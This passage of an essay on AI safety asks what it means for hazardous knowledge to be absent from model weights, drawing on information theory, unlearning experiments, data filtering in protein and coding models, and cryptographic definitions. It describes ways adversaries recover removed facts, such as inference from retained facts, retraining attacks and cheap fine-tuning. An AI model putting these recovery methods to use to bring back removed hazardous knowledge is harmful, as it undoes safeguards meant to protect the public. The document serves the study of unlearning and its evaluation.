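If the lower limit is zero, a leak of exactly zero may be possible. Researchers call this perfect privacy when the result still carries some information about the data. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2015) gives the condition for it, building on earlier work by Berger and Yeung. Each possible version of the benign facts implies a list of probabilities for the target's answers. Perfect privacy is possible exactly when these lists are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one list can be made by adding and subtracting multiples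 of the others. The target is then called "weakly independent" of the benign facts.

Suppose, for example, that a benign fact has three equally likely answers, and that the probability of the hazardous answer being "yes" is 20% under the first, 50% under the second, and 80% under the third. The first and third average to 50%, the same as the second. A model can therefore encode whether the second answer is correct without revealing anything about the hazardous fact, as long as it contains no information about which of the other two is correct when the second is not. This model keeps 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in the benign fact.

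The condition always holds if the benign facts have more possible versions than the target has answers. A hundred yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so a model could keep some information about any realistic collection of benign facts without leaking any about the target.

Even in small cases, a useful model can fail to meet the definition. Asoodeh and colleagues show that if the target and the only benign fact are both yes-or-no and depend on each other, a process that sees only the benign fact must discard it entirely to reveal nothing about the target. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, prove the same for two correlated quantities with a joint Gaussian distribution. For example, if a compound's boiling point were correlated in this way with a hazardous measurement, however weakly, keeping any information about the boiling point would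 shift the odds on the hazardous measurement.

The Gaussian case fails because the hazardous number, given the benign one, follows a bell curve whose centre moves with the benign number. The distribution of the hazardous number is therefore a blurred copy of the distribution of the benign one. Gaussian blurring is reversible in principle, so two different distributions of the benign number can't produce the same distribution of the hazardous one.

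Rassouli and Gündüz also show that perfect privacy is possible in the Gaussian case if the process has access to the hazardous number as well. It can then subtract the part of the benign number that can be predicted from the hazardous one and keep the rest. This matters for unlearning because a developer who wants to remove a fact usually knows what it is.

### A small price in bits

These results suggest that zero information might be cheap. Suppose that the model's weights carry no information about Y, and let R be the retained data. Then

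I(W;R) ≤ I(W;R,Y) = I(W;Y) + I(W;R|Y) = I(W;R|Y) ≤ H(R|Y).

The first step holds because the weights contain at least as much information about R and Y together as about R alone. The chain rule then splits the total, and I(W;Y) drops out because it is zero. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive this bound for the related problem of removing a concept such as gender from the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or texts.

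Since H(R|Y) = H(R) − I(R;Y), the model must lack only as many bits about the retained data as those data carry about the target. If the target has four possible answers, this is at most 2 bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Such a model already discards nearly all the particulars of its training text, so having to discard 2 more bits barely constrains it.

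A model may not be able to reach this upper bound. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach it in a special case, where the representations for each value of the concept follow the same distribution up to relabelling. Their simplest example has four equally likely representations, two in each group. Merging the first from each group into one new representation, and the second from each group into another, keeps 1 of the 2 original bits. The result contains no information about the group. The exclusive-or example has the same structure, with forgetting B₂ as the merging step.

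If the distributions differ, the method still achieves perfect erasure, but it keeps less information than the ceiling allows. In both cases, it requires knowing the exact distributions. In tests on synthetic data, where these were known, it removed the concept and kept far more information than rival methods that also removed it. For gender in word representations and religion in representations of online comments, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. They measured less leakage than with any rival method, but the proof of zero leakage no longer applied.

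A language model developer is in a much worse position because nobody can write down the relevant distribution, which covers the hazardous fact and every benign fact jointly.

### A large price in correct answers

The number of bits a model loses can also understate the loss that users would notice. Suppose that the answers to a thousand exam questions all depend on one yes-or-no principle of chemistry, which also determines the hazardous fact. Together, the answers contain only 1 bit, because anyone who knows one of them knows them all. A model with no information about the hazard lacks only that bit, but it has to guess the answer to every question, so it gets 500 wrong on average.

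Removing a target can also require forgetting only a small part of the information that determines it. If the target is the exclusive-or of a thousand independent facts, forgetting any one of them is enough. How many correct answers the model loses depends on how many useful questions rely on the information it has to forget.

Even when a benign fact is only weakly connected to the hazard, preventing any leak can make a model much less accurate on that fact. Knowing the benign fact with three possible answers gives only 0.19 bits of information about the hazard. But a model that leaks nothing, and whose developer did not use the hazardous answer in training it, can get the benign fact right at most two times out of three.

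Rassouli and Gündüz work through a similar case in which the benign fact has four possible answers, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the secret has two. Knowing the benign fact reveals only 0.13 bits about the secret. They calculate that the best process that leaks nothing about the secret gets the benign fact wrong 28% of the time. Someone who knew nothing and always guessed the most likely answer would be wrong 50% of the time, so the process leaves more than half of those errors in place.

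That figure assumes a process that uses only the benign fact. If the developer can also use the secret, the error rate in the same example falls to about 17%. The developer leaves the model fully accurate when the secret has its more likely value, and otherwise adds just enough errors to give the model's answers the same distribution in both cases.

A simple rule shows why some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that someone with a correct list of the benign facts could guess the target with probability a, and that nobody could do better than p without it. Let δ be the probability that the model gets at least one of the benign facts wrong. An attacker can ask the model for the whole list and make the best guess from its answers. This succeeds at least a − δ of the time, because the model's list differs from the correct one only with probability δ. If the weights carry no information about the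 target, the attacker can't beat p. Therefore

δ ≥ a − p.

In the anniversary example, where 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, a is 1 and p is 1/2. A model whose weights contain no information about the founding year must get the anniversary wrong at least half the time, averaged over training runs and the two possible worlds. In the exclusive-or example, it must get at least one of the two facts wrong half the time.

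The hundred clues are a harder case for the argument, because they allow a solution that does much less damage to the model than deletion. With a at 0.84 and p at 0.5, the rule requires only that the model get at least one of the hundred clues wrong about a third of the time. Many useful models would make mistakes more often than that. A developer who knows the target could also start with a model that knows every clue and corrupt one in eleven of the clues that agree with the target. Each clue would then agree with the target exactly half the time, and the clues together would carry no information about it, but the model would still answer 95% of them correctly.

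Accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether a model leaks. Another model could be 95% accurate but make its errors at random. Each of its answers would agree with the target 54.5% of the time, and a majority vote over them would still find the target about 82% of the time. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce errors aimed at one particular hazard. To produce them deliberately, the developer has to know which facts are clues and exactly how strong each one is. A mistake in estimating those strengths leaves some information in the model, and correcting for one hazard does not remove information about another.

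The argument rules out only a model that gets all the relevant benign facts right and carries no information about a target they bear on. It leaves open a model that makes carefully chosen mistakes, though nobody has shown how to build one for a real hazard. When the benign facts determine the target, as the anniversary does, the model would have to make so many mistakes that it would be useless on those facts.

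### Learners that must store irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) show in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for some tasks, a good learner must retain irrelevant details of its training data. Learning a task well therefore does not guarantee that a model will discard every trace of the hazard.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. The data come from many groups, each with its own random string of d bits. A training example names a group and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. Noise may flip some of the bits. The learner later sees another beginning from one of the groups and has to predict the next bit. If the groups are equally common and there are as many groups as training examples, about 37% of the examples will be the only one from their group.

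When a group has only one example in the training data, that example is the learner's only source on the group. A later question might depend on any bit of it, so a learner must store almost all of the bits to be nearly as accurate as possible. In the version without noise, a learner whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best possible must retain roughly 86% of the bits in a lone example of average length.

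Most of this turns out to be irrelevant. Brown and colleagues measure how much an observer who already knows the true distribution, including every group's string, can still learn about the training data from the model. This observer can learn only noise and accidental detail. They prove that for n examples of d bits each, any nearly optimal learner must store an amount of such detail proportional to n × d, whatever its learning algorithm or kind of model. The learner can't discard the irrelevant parts because, with one example per group, it can't tell which parts they are.

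The result assumes that the groups are independent of each other, which greatly simplifies real language. It also depends on some groups having only one example in the training data. If the learner gets several examples from every group, a much smaller model can be enough. A large language model cannot store its whole training text, so it cannot be doing what the theorem requires of a nearly optimal learner. The theorem also concerns details of the training data in general, which may or may not contain information about a hazardous fact. It removes one reason to expect hazardous traces to vanish by themselves, but does not prove that they remain.

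Brown and colleagues note that their theorems bound mutual information but don't establish that an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the data. However, they tried simple attacks on small models trained on synthetic data for another of their tasks, sorting strings of bits into groups. Using only the models' outputs, the attacks recovered an average of over 97% of the bits in the lone examples. These results don't show whether limited computation would protect a fact in a large model.

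### Allowing a small leak

If requiring zero information is too strict, the definition can allow a little. A developer might claim that a model carries at most ε bits about the target, I(W;Y) ≤ ε, for some small ε. This avoids the absurd result that a fact counts as present because one weight is slightly more likely to be positive.

Fano's inequality, used earlier to convert accuracy into bits, also shows how a limit on bits limits an attacker's accuracy, as Calmon and colleagues point out. For a yes-or-no target with even odds, an attacker limited to 0.01 bits of information can guess correctly at most 56% of the time. That maximum rises to 68% at 0.1 bits and 89% at 0.5 bits.

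However, the limit is an average over training runs, so it can still allow a rare run to leak a secret in full. Suppose one training run in 3,800 leaves the whole 38-bit password of eight random letters in the weights, where an attacker can recognise it, and the other runs leave nothing. The mutual information is only about 0.01 bits, but the attacker's chance of guessing the password on the first try rises from one in 209 billion to one in 3,800.

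In a related criticism, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) argue in *Bottleneck Problems* that mutual information is mainly justified when someone observes many independent samples, and is only a proxy for the chance of a correct guess in a single case. They propose other measures, including Arimoto's mutual information, which corresponds exactly to that chance. They also note that mutual information is hard to estimate from data. The variance of some popular neural network estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. A developer who promised at most 0.01 bits would find it very hard to show that they had kept the promise.

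The developer would also have to apply the limit to all the benign facts together. Each of the hundred clues passes a limit of 0.01 bits on its own. But if the limit covers the whole model, and each clue is either kept intact or deleted, the developer can keep only one. A limit of 0.1 bits allows about fourteen. To keep all hundred, the developer would have to accept a limit of about 0.49 bits and an attacker who is right 84% of the time.

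Allowing a small leak ε instead of requiring zero does not help when the benign facts nearly determine the target. By the inequality, ε must be at least I(B;Y) − H(B|W). If the model contains the WHO's anniversary, this minimum is the full 1 bit that separates 1948 from 1949, so the limit allows the model to reveal the whole fact. If the benign facts would let someone guess a yes-or-no target with 99% confidence, a model that contains them all leaks at least 0.92 bits. Measuring the leak by correct guesses does not help either, because the attacker can guess correctly. The developer has to make the model worse at recalling the benign facts or accept that it still contains the hazardous one.

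## How much harmless data reveal about hazardous facts

The argument that zero information is unachievable depends on benign facts that bear on the hazardous one. The WHO's anniversary bears on its founding year, but the hundred clues were hypothetical, and we can't learn by reasoning alone how often real facts are connected in this way. Two kinds of experiment come closest to answering that question. In one, researchers remove a fact from a trained model and check whether the model's remaining knowledge still reveals it. In the other, they train a model without some of the material on a subject and measure how much it learns about the subject anyway.

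### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model keeps the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can put the two together. This example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call a fact deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what the model retains. Let K be the facts the model had at first and F the facts it has forgotten. Let Ω(K∖F) be everything that one can derive from the remaining facts by applying a fixed list of rules over and over. The model has deeply unlearned a target k if

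k ∉ Ω(K∖F).

In the example, forgetting the target and either of the two supporting facts is enough. In a larger family, a relationship may follow from many combinations of facts, and the developer has to delete at least one fact from each. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if it prevents the target from being deduced and no smaller part of it would. They score an unlearning method by its recall, the largest share of any one minimal set that the model has forgotten, and by its accuracy, the share of the facts outside that set that the model retains.

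Researchers invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then tried to remove 55 relationships one at a time with four unlearning methods. No method scored 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best method, running training in reverse, reached a recall of 0.75 on a version of Llama 2 when accuracy was at least 0.8. It could remove a target alone with little other damage. Removing the facts that implied the target as well could mean forgetting more than ten other facts, and the method also damaged unrelated family relationships.

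A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, because under the definition any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from something the model retains.

Wu and colleagues deliberately built this family network so that the benign facts reveal the target completely. They had first looked at real databases and found few cases where one fact followed from others, partly, they thought, because the databases had gaps and errors. The facts in the network were also new to the models, and Deeb and Roger warned that fine-tuned facts can behave differently under unlearning.

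Real evidence is usually weaker than a rule. Even in the example, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which shares its main title with the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues. They took 200 real facts that each of two models knew, from a database built largely on Wikipedia. They then applied unlearning, asked the model about related facts up to three steps away, and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence. Another language model saw only these related facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the fact meant to be forgotten.

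One fact targeted for unlearning was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning left the model with low confidence in this fact. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the targeted fact from those two.

In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective once the judge could use related facts. One method, applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, lowered the judge's rating by 39% when the judge considered the target alone, but by only 24% when it also considered related facts. This method left 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Another method, applied to a Llama model, lowered the rating by 90% even with related facts included, but left only 18% of the neighbouring answers unchanged.

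The judge's ratings agreed well with those of three PhD students on 50 test cases. However, the judge was shown the target, and it is easier to recognise support for a given answer than to find the answer. Another firm could have designed a building for the same owner, so an attacker who started from the question "who designed Brookfield Place?" might infer much less from the same two facts than the judge did.

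A developer could also remove the supporting facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on two larger models, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. If a developer removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the model may still contain the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. Wang and colleagues searched each model for chains of facts that support a target. They then compared removing the target alone, with every supporting fact, and with a "minimum cut". A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they had found, where a fact weighs more if the model has higher confidence in it.

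The results below are for one unlearning method. The first figure for each model is a score, out of 1, for how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains. The second is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Gemma 4 (31B): chains weakened | Gemma 4: neighbours unchanged | Qwen3.5 (27B): chains weakened | Qwen3.5: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
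| Target only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

On Qwen3.5, the minimum cut achieved most of the effect of full removal with much less collateral damage. This is some evidence that carefully chosen gaps can protect a target without destroying all the knowledge near it. However, the cut can only break chains that the search finds. On Gemma 4, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 from a map of the novels that the researchers had built separately. On Qwen3.5, the average score also fell from 0.99 to 0.73 when the number of targets rose from 50 to 200. But the researchers chose the targets with the most supporting chains, so an ordinary fact may be easier to isolate.

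Whether a model reveals a fact that survived unlearning also depends on the form of the question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with six logical structures. A chained question, for example, asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A method that subtracts a learned change from the weights lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 64% on chained questions, but by only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another method made the model 44% more accurate on the backward questions than before unlearning. Yet running training in reverse suppressed answers to the backward questions better than answers to direct ones, so no single structure is always the hardest to block.

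A correct answer to an indirect question need not reveal the whole fact. "Europe" narrows down Louis Joseph's country but doesn't identify it.

These studies show that supporting facts often survive in a model that has lost the target fact. But most of them use a list of rules or an outside judge, not the model, to infer the target from those facts. Qian and colleagues questioned the model itself, but it had been trained on the removed facts, so a correct answer may come from a remnant of the fact rather than an inference. The studies leave open whether a model that never saw the target would learn it from other material.

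### Clues scattered across documents

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that this can happen. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. None of the statements identified the city.

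When asked afterwards, the models named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city, such as which food is local to it, where they put an average probability of 57% on the right answer when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. The inference must have happened largely in training, because models given the same kind of statements in the prompt instead essentially failed.

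Treutlein and colleagues found that the effect was unreliable, with results that varied a lot and depended on the wording of the prompt. On a task with hidden arithmetic functions, models could often state a simple rule such as "add 14" but struggled with more complicated ones. They did poorly, though better than chance, when they had to work out which two functions out of five had produced unlabelled data. The researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in any setting that mattered for safety.

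The training data were also unusually helpful, with thousands of clues about each city and nothing else. In an ordinary corpus, the clues to a hazardous fact would be much sparser. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and both are now much less capable than the best models. The experiment is therefore best taken as proof that the effect exists, since its failure rates are little evidence of how current models would perform.

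A model that fails to name the city may still reveal it through benign facts, in this case its distances from other cities. For distant places, the models' estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. An attacker could ask for the distances to a dozen known cities and use a globe to locate the hidden one, even if the model had not inferred which city it was. Errors of that size are unlikely to make the attacker mistake Paris for Tokyo.

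### Protein models trained without viruses

Filtering experiments are closer to a developer's situation, because the model trains from scratch on a broad collection of data with one subject removed. The most informative one for this question concerns proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden ones much as a text model learns to predict words. Such models are useful in medicine but might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so the developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left much of the viral data out of training.

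In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering works. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a full protein database and on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the database. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%.

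In one test, the model predicted how mutations change a protein's behaviour. Laboratories had already measured these effects in 31 datasets on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and the measured ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For the filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071. The filtered models therefore gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they gained 99% as much (95% confidence interval 96 to 103%).

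So the models learned something about viral mutations from the remaining data, but probably much less than they would have from the viral data. This filter left in the close non-viral relatives of viral proteins, so some of the 36% may come from those relatives rather than from general regularities about proteins.

Within this range of sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, although larger models might be expected to close it by making better use of indirect evidence. Filtering made no significant difference to the viral mutation scores of the three smaller models, but it lowered the 650-million-parameter model's score by 0.068 and the largest model's by 0.124. The filtered models still improved with size, but the unfiltered ones improved more.

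Most of the loss was in Retroviridae, the virus family that includes HIV. On the six sets of measurements from that family, the largest model's correlation fell by 0.342 (interval 0.203 to 0.481). For Orthomyxoviridae, the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 across nine sets. For Flaviviridae it fell by 0.294, but with only three sets the interval included zero. Among families with enough test sequences, Retroviridae also accounted for about 77.5% of the loss on the basic task of filling in hidden amino acids.

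Filtering may have lowered performance on influenza proteins only slightly because the unfiltered models had learned little about them, rather than because harmless data reveal nearly everything about them. Models of this design are relatively weak on viral proteins in general, and a filter can't remove what a model wouldn't have learned anyway. Performance on Retroviridae could fall further because the unfiltered models did best on that family, so the larger drop there doesn't establish that harmless data reveal little about retroviruses.

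Other results suggest that models learn little about one viral family from data on others. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest. In the larger models, filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. That makes sense if stability depends mostly on chemistry that all proteins share, while fitness depends more on the functions a particular virus needs.

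Anyone with the missing data could undo the protection cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Restoring only its mutation predictions took about a third of that computation. The 650-million-parameter model needed about a quarter as much computation as the largest, and the 150-million-parameter model about a fiftieth. These figures leave out the work of collecting the sequences, most of which are public.

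This recovery adds the missing knowledge from outside, so it does not show that the filtered weights contained any of it. In a more relevant run, the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which its filter would have allowed. The model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate collection of 16 viral measurements, the same training closed 33%. The knowledge behind these gains came from permitted data. Either the weights already held information about viral proteins that the standard test failed to bring out, or the new measurements taught the model general lessons that also apply to viruses.

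The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter had removed something that the non-viral measurements did not replace. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, used a single design, and measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### A hacking test after filtering

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with a much larger language model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the removal covered both the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot says it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would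 push the limits of cyber capability, while keeping the model's general programming skills.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released, filtered model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The released model kept 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

One natural explanation is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, find bugs and work out what causes them already has many of the skills an attack requires. A developer who wants a model to program very well can't remove those skills from it.

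However, the result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 a lot further, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. The filter may also have missed relevant material. And because the unfiltered version already solves nine tasks in ten, the test has little room to show a difference, although filtering did double the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without a version that never saw any attack material, we can't tell how much of the 81% comes from harmless programming data.

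The test also measures skill. The model is given the software it works on, and much of the information needed for a successful attack is in that software rather than in the weights. A model could therefore score high even if its weights contain few specific facts about attacks.

### Test scores and bits

These studies measure how well a particular model, judge or training run does at a particular task, not I(W;Y). The weights may hold far more information than that task reveals.

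The hidden cities show how large the difference can be. They are a rare case where the target is easy to treat as a random variable, because the names were arbitrary. If each of the five cities is equally likely to lie behind a given name, identifying it takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Fano's inequality converts the 56% success rate into a floor:

I(W;Y) ≥ 2.32 − h(0.56) − 0.44 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.45 bits.

An attacker who asked the same models for distances and used a globe would probably get nearly all of the 2.32 bits.

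For the protein models, the target, Y, would be the outcome of laboratory measurements on viral proteins, and someone would first have to specify what other outcomes were possible and how likely each was. The results on hidden amino acids are in nats, but they do not determine the amount of information, because if a model makes poor use of what its weights contain, its average loss is higher than the uncertainty that remains given the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has no obvious Y, because skill at attacking unfamiliar software has no list of possible answers.

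With that caution, how much benign data reveal about hazardous facts seems to vary widely. Family relationships can be deduced almost completely from one another. Non-viral proteins reveal part of what can be learned about viral mutations, and the large drop for retroviruses suggests that much of the rest has to come from viral data. Programming may provide most of the skill of hacking, but the Kimi result can't establish that. None of the experiments tests a specific hazardous fact, such as a step that makes a pathogen spread more easily, and such a fact could resemble any of these cases.

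Under the zero-information definition, the filtered protein models count as having knowledge of viral mutations because they learned something about them from permitted data, however little. A developer deciding whether to filter still has good reason to care how much they learned. Filtering deprived the models of most of the improvement on viral mutations that they would have gained from scale, and they lost almost nothing on other proteins.

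## Definitions that limit the adversary's computation

Mutual information also counts answers that the weights determine but nobody could work out from them. Suppose someone draws two random prime numbers of about 300 digits each, multiplies them, and publishes only the product, N. A computer can do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding N's prime factors would take far too long on existing computers with any published method. Let the target Y be the smaller prime, and suppose a model has learned N from a public web page.

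A whole number has only one set of prime factors, so N determines Y. Someone with the weights and unlimited computation could work out Y exactly, so I(W;Y) equals the full entropy of Y, nearly 1,000 bits. By the zero-information definition, this model contains as much information about the secret prime as a model that prints it on request.

Conditioning on N, which is public, does not distinguish a model that stores N from one that stores the prime. For the first model, I(W;Y|N) = 0, which seems right because an adversary who already has N learns nothing more from the weights. But I(W;Y|N) is also 0 for the second model, because an unlimited adversary could have found the prime from N without help. *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) uses the same case to separate information from knowledge. If Alice tells Bob the prime factors of a number he already has, he gains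 no information in the technical sense, but he can now do calculations that were out of his reach before, such as finding square roots modulo that number.

The same problem arises for any fact that follows from public knowledge by a very long calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an adversary with the rules and unlimited computation can find it without AlphaZero. Given the rules, AlphaZero's weights carry no information about which moves are best, although they take up megabytes and the program plays better than any human.

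Public science may already determine some hazardous facts. Suppose that the published laws of physics determine which mutation lets a virus spread between mammals, and that a long enough simulation would find it. Let Z stand for public science. Then H(Y|Z) = 0, so I(W;Y|Z) = 0 for every model, including one that recites the mutation. If the definition leaves Z out, a model that knows enough physics counts as containing the mutation, even if the simulation would take too long to run in practice. An adversary with unlimited computation could derive the mutation from public science without the model, so assuming such an adversary is a poor way to measure what a model adds.

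### Secrecy against a limited opponent

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon considered an enemy who intercepts an encrypted message and has unlimited time and manpower to study it. Secrecy is perfect if reading the encrypted message doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible original message. Zero-information absence is the same condition, with the weights as the encrypted message and the target as the original message.

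Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages, where a key is the secret setting that sender and receiver share. Perfectly hiding a 38-bit password therefore requires a key of at least 38 bits. Most ciphers use a short key for much longer messages, so an enemy who could try every key would usually find only one that produces sensible text.

For these ciphers, Shannon proposed a separate measure called practical secrecy, the average amount of work needed to break them. This work is easy to overestimate. People can break a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, by hand, even though it allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys and a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. They can do this because some letters are much more common than others. Counting the letters in a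 200-letter cryptogram cuts the number of plausible keys to about 2 × 10¹⁴, and around 30 letters of cryptogram are normally enough to leave only one sensible solution.

Shannon concluded that a designer has to be sure that no method, standard or not, breaks the cipher easily. He suggested that one way to do this is to build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem known to be laborious.

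*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines security against an enemy with limited computation. An enemy who must guess something about a message without seeing the cryptogram does best by naming the most likely answer. The encryption is "semantically secure" if seeing the cryptogram does not noticeably raise the success rate of any enemy with limited computation, whatever the enemy chooses to guess. Goldwasser and Micali describe this as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for such enemies.

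These definitions let the adversary try to guess any property of the message, because a cipher can hide a message as a whole and still reveal part of it. In an earlier scheme for playing poker by telephone, for example, a player could easily compute one bit of information about cards that should have stayed hidden.

Goldwasser and Micali's method encrypts one bit at a time, using a published number N whose prime factors only the receiver knows. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. To send a 1, the sender first multiplies the square by a fixed published number, chosen so that the remainder is one that no square leaves. Someone who knows the factors of N can quickly tell the two kinds of remainder apart. Goldwasser and Micali assume that nobody else can, which has not been proved, but they do prove that anyone who broke the encryption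 could also tell the remainders apart without knowing the factors.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) argued in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* that knowledge is relative to the receiver's computing resources. If A sends B a string of n random bits, B receives n bits of information but no knowledge, because B could have tossed the coins himself. A message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not have done. They imagine a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The call is not worth making if the reporter, working alone, could type out conversations just like the ones the two would have.

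By this standard, weights that store the public number N give an adversary no knowledge of its factors, while weights that store the factors give a great deal.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tried to count knowledge in bits but, according to Goldreich and Petrank, later dropped this measure because they found it inadequate. By that count, someone who reveals a long secret half the time, and otherwise sends nothing, gives away at most one bit, which is as much as someone could give away by answering a single yes-or-no question. A limit on mutual information has a similar weakness, as the leaked password showed, and a success rate is easier to interpret.

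### Defining bounded absence

Bounded absence combines these ideas. Whoever makes the claim states a time budget t, in computing steps; the adversary's auxiliary knowledge Z, which is everything it has apart from the weights; and a success margin δ. (This δ is not the error rate that the same letter stood for in the rule about benign facts.) Let p be the probability of the most likely answer, which is also the success rate of the best blind guess. Then Y is absent from the weights W within these limits if

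Pr[A(W,Z) = Y] ≤ p + δ

for every program A that runs for at most t steps.

The probability is an average over the possible answers, the randomness in training, and any random choices the program makes. The adversary must choose the program before the answer is drawn. Otherwise, a program that just prints "1948" would obtain the WHO's founding year in one step, whatever the weights contained. A definition that limits computation must therefore still specify what could have differed if the answer had been different.

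Deeb and Roger's retraining attack is a program of this kind. Z includes the removed facts that the attacker retrains on, t must be large enough for a fine-tuning run, and p is 25%. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the attack had a 64.3% success rate after RMU, so the historical dates are not absent at that budget for any δ below 0.39. With their best unlearning method, δ must be at least 0.06 for the dates to count as absent. It may have to be much larger, because another program might do better on the same budget.

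Cryptographic definitions usually allow the adversary any running time that grows polynomially with the length of the key. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any other time limit would also work and that they chose this one partly for simplicity. A polynomial limit suits ciphers because users can lengthen the key until breaking the cipher takes more computation than an adversary has. But a finished model has a fixed size, so a limit on how running time grows does not restrict what an adversary can do to it. A claim about a single model therefore needs to specify a maximum number of steps.

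The margin also has to suit the target. A margin of 0.01 is strict for a yes-or-no question, but for the eight-letter password it would let an adversary succeed one time in a hundred instead of one in 209 billion.

The margin can be zero even when the weights contain information about the target. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with 90% probability, and the weights hold a trace that is right 60% of the time. Even when the trace indicates "no", the probability of "yes" is still 86%. An adversary therefore does best by always guessing "yes", with or without the trace, so the margin is zero. If both answers were equally likely, the same trace would give a margin of 0.1. Goldwasser and Micali avoid this problem by requiring security for every probability distribution over the messages, and a claim of absence could do the same.

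Whether knowledge is absent also depends on the question, because a model can lack the secret primes but still contain a fact about them. For example, anyone can tell from N whether the two primes leave the same remainder when divided by 4. A large prime always leaves 1 or 3, so N leaves 1 if the two remainders match and 3 if they differ. The last two digits of N are enough to check this.

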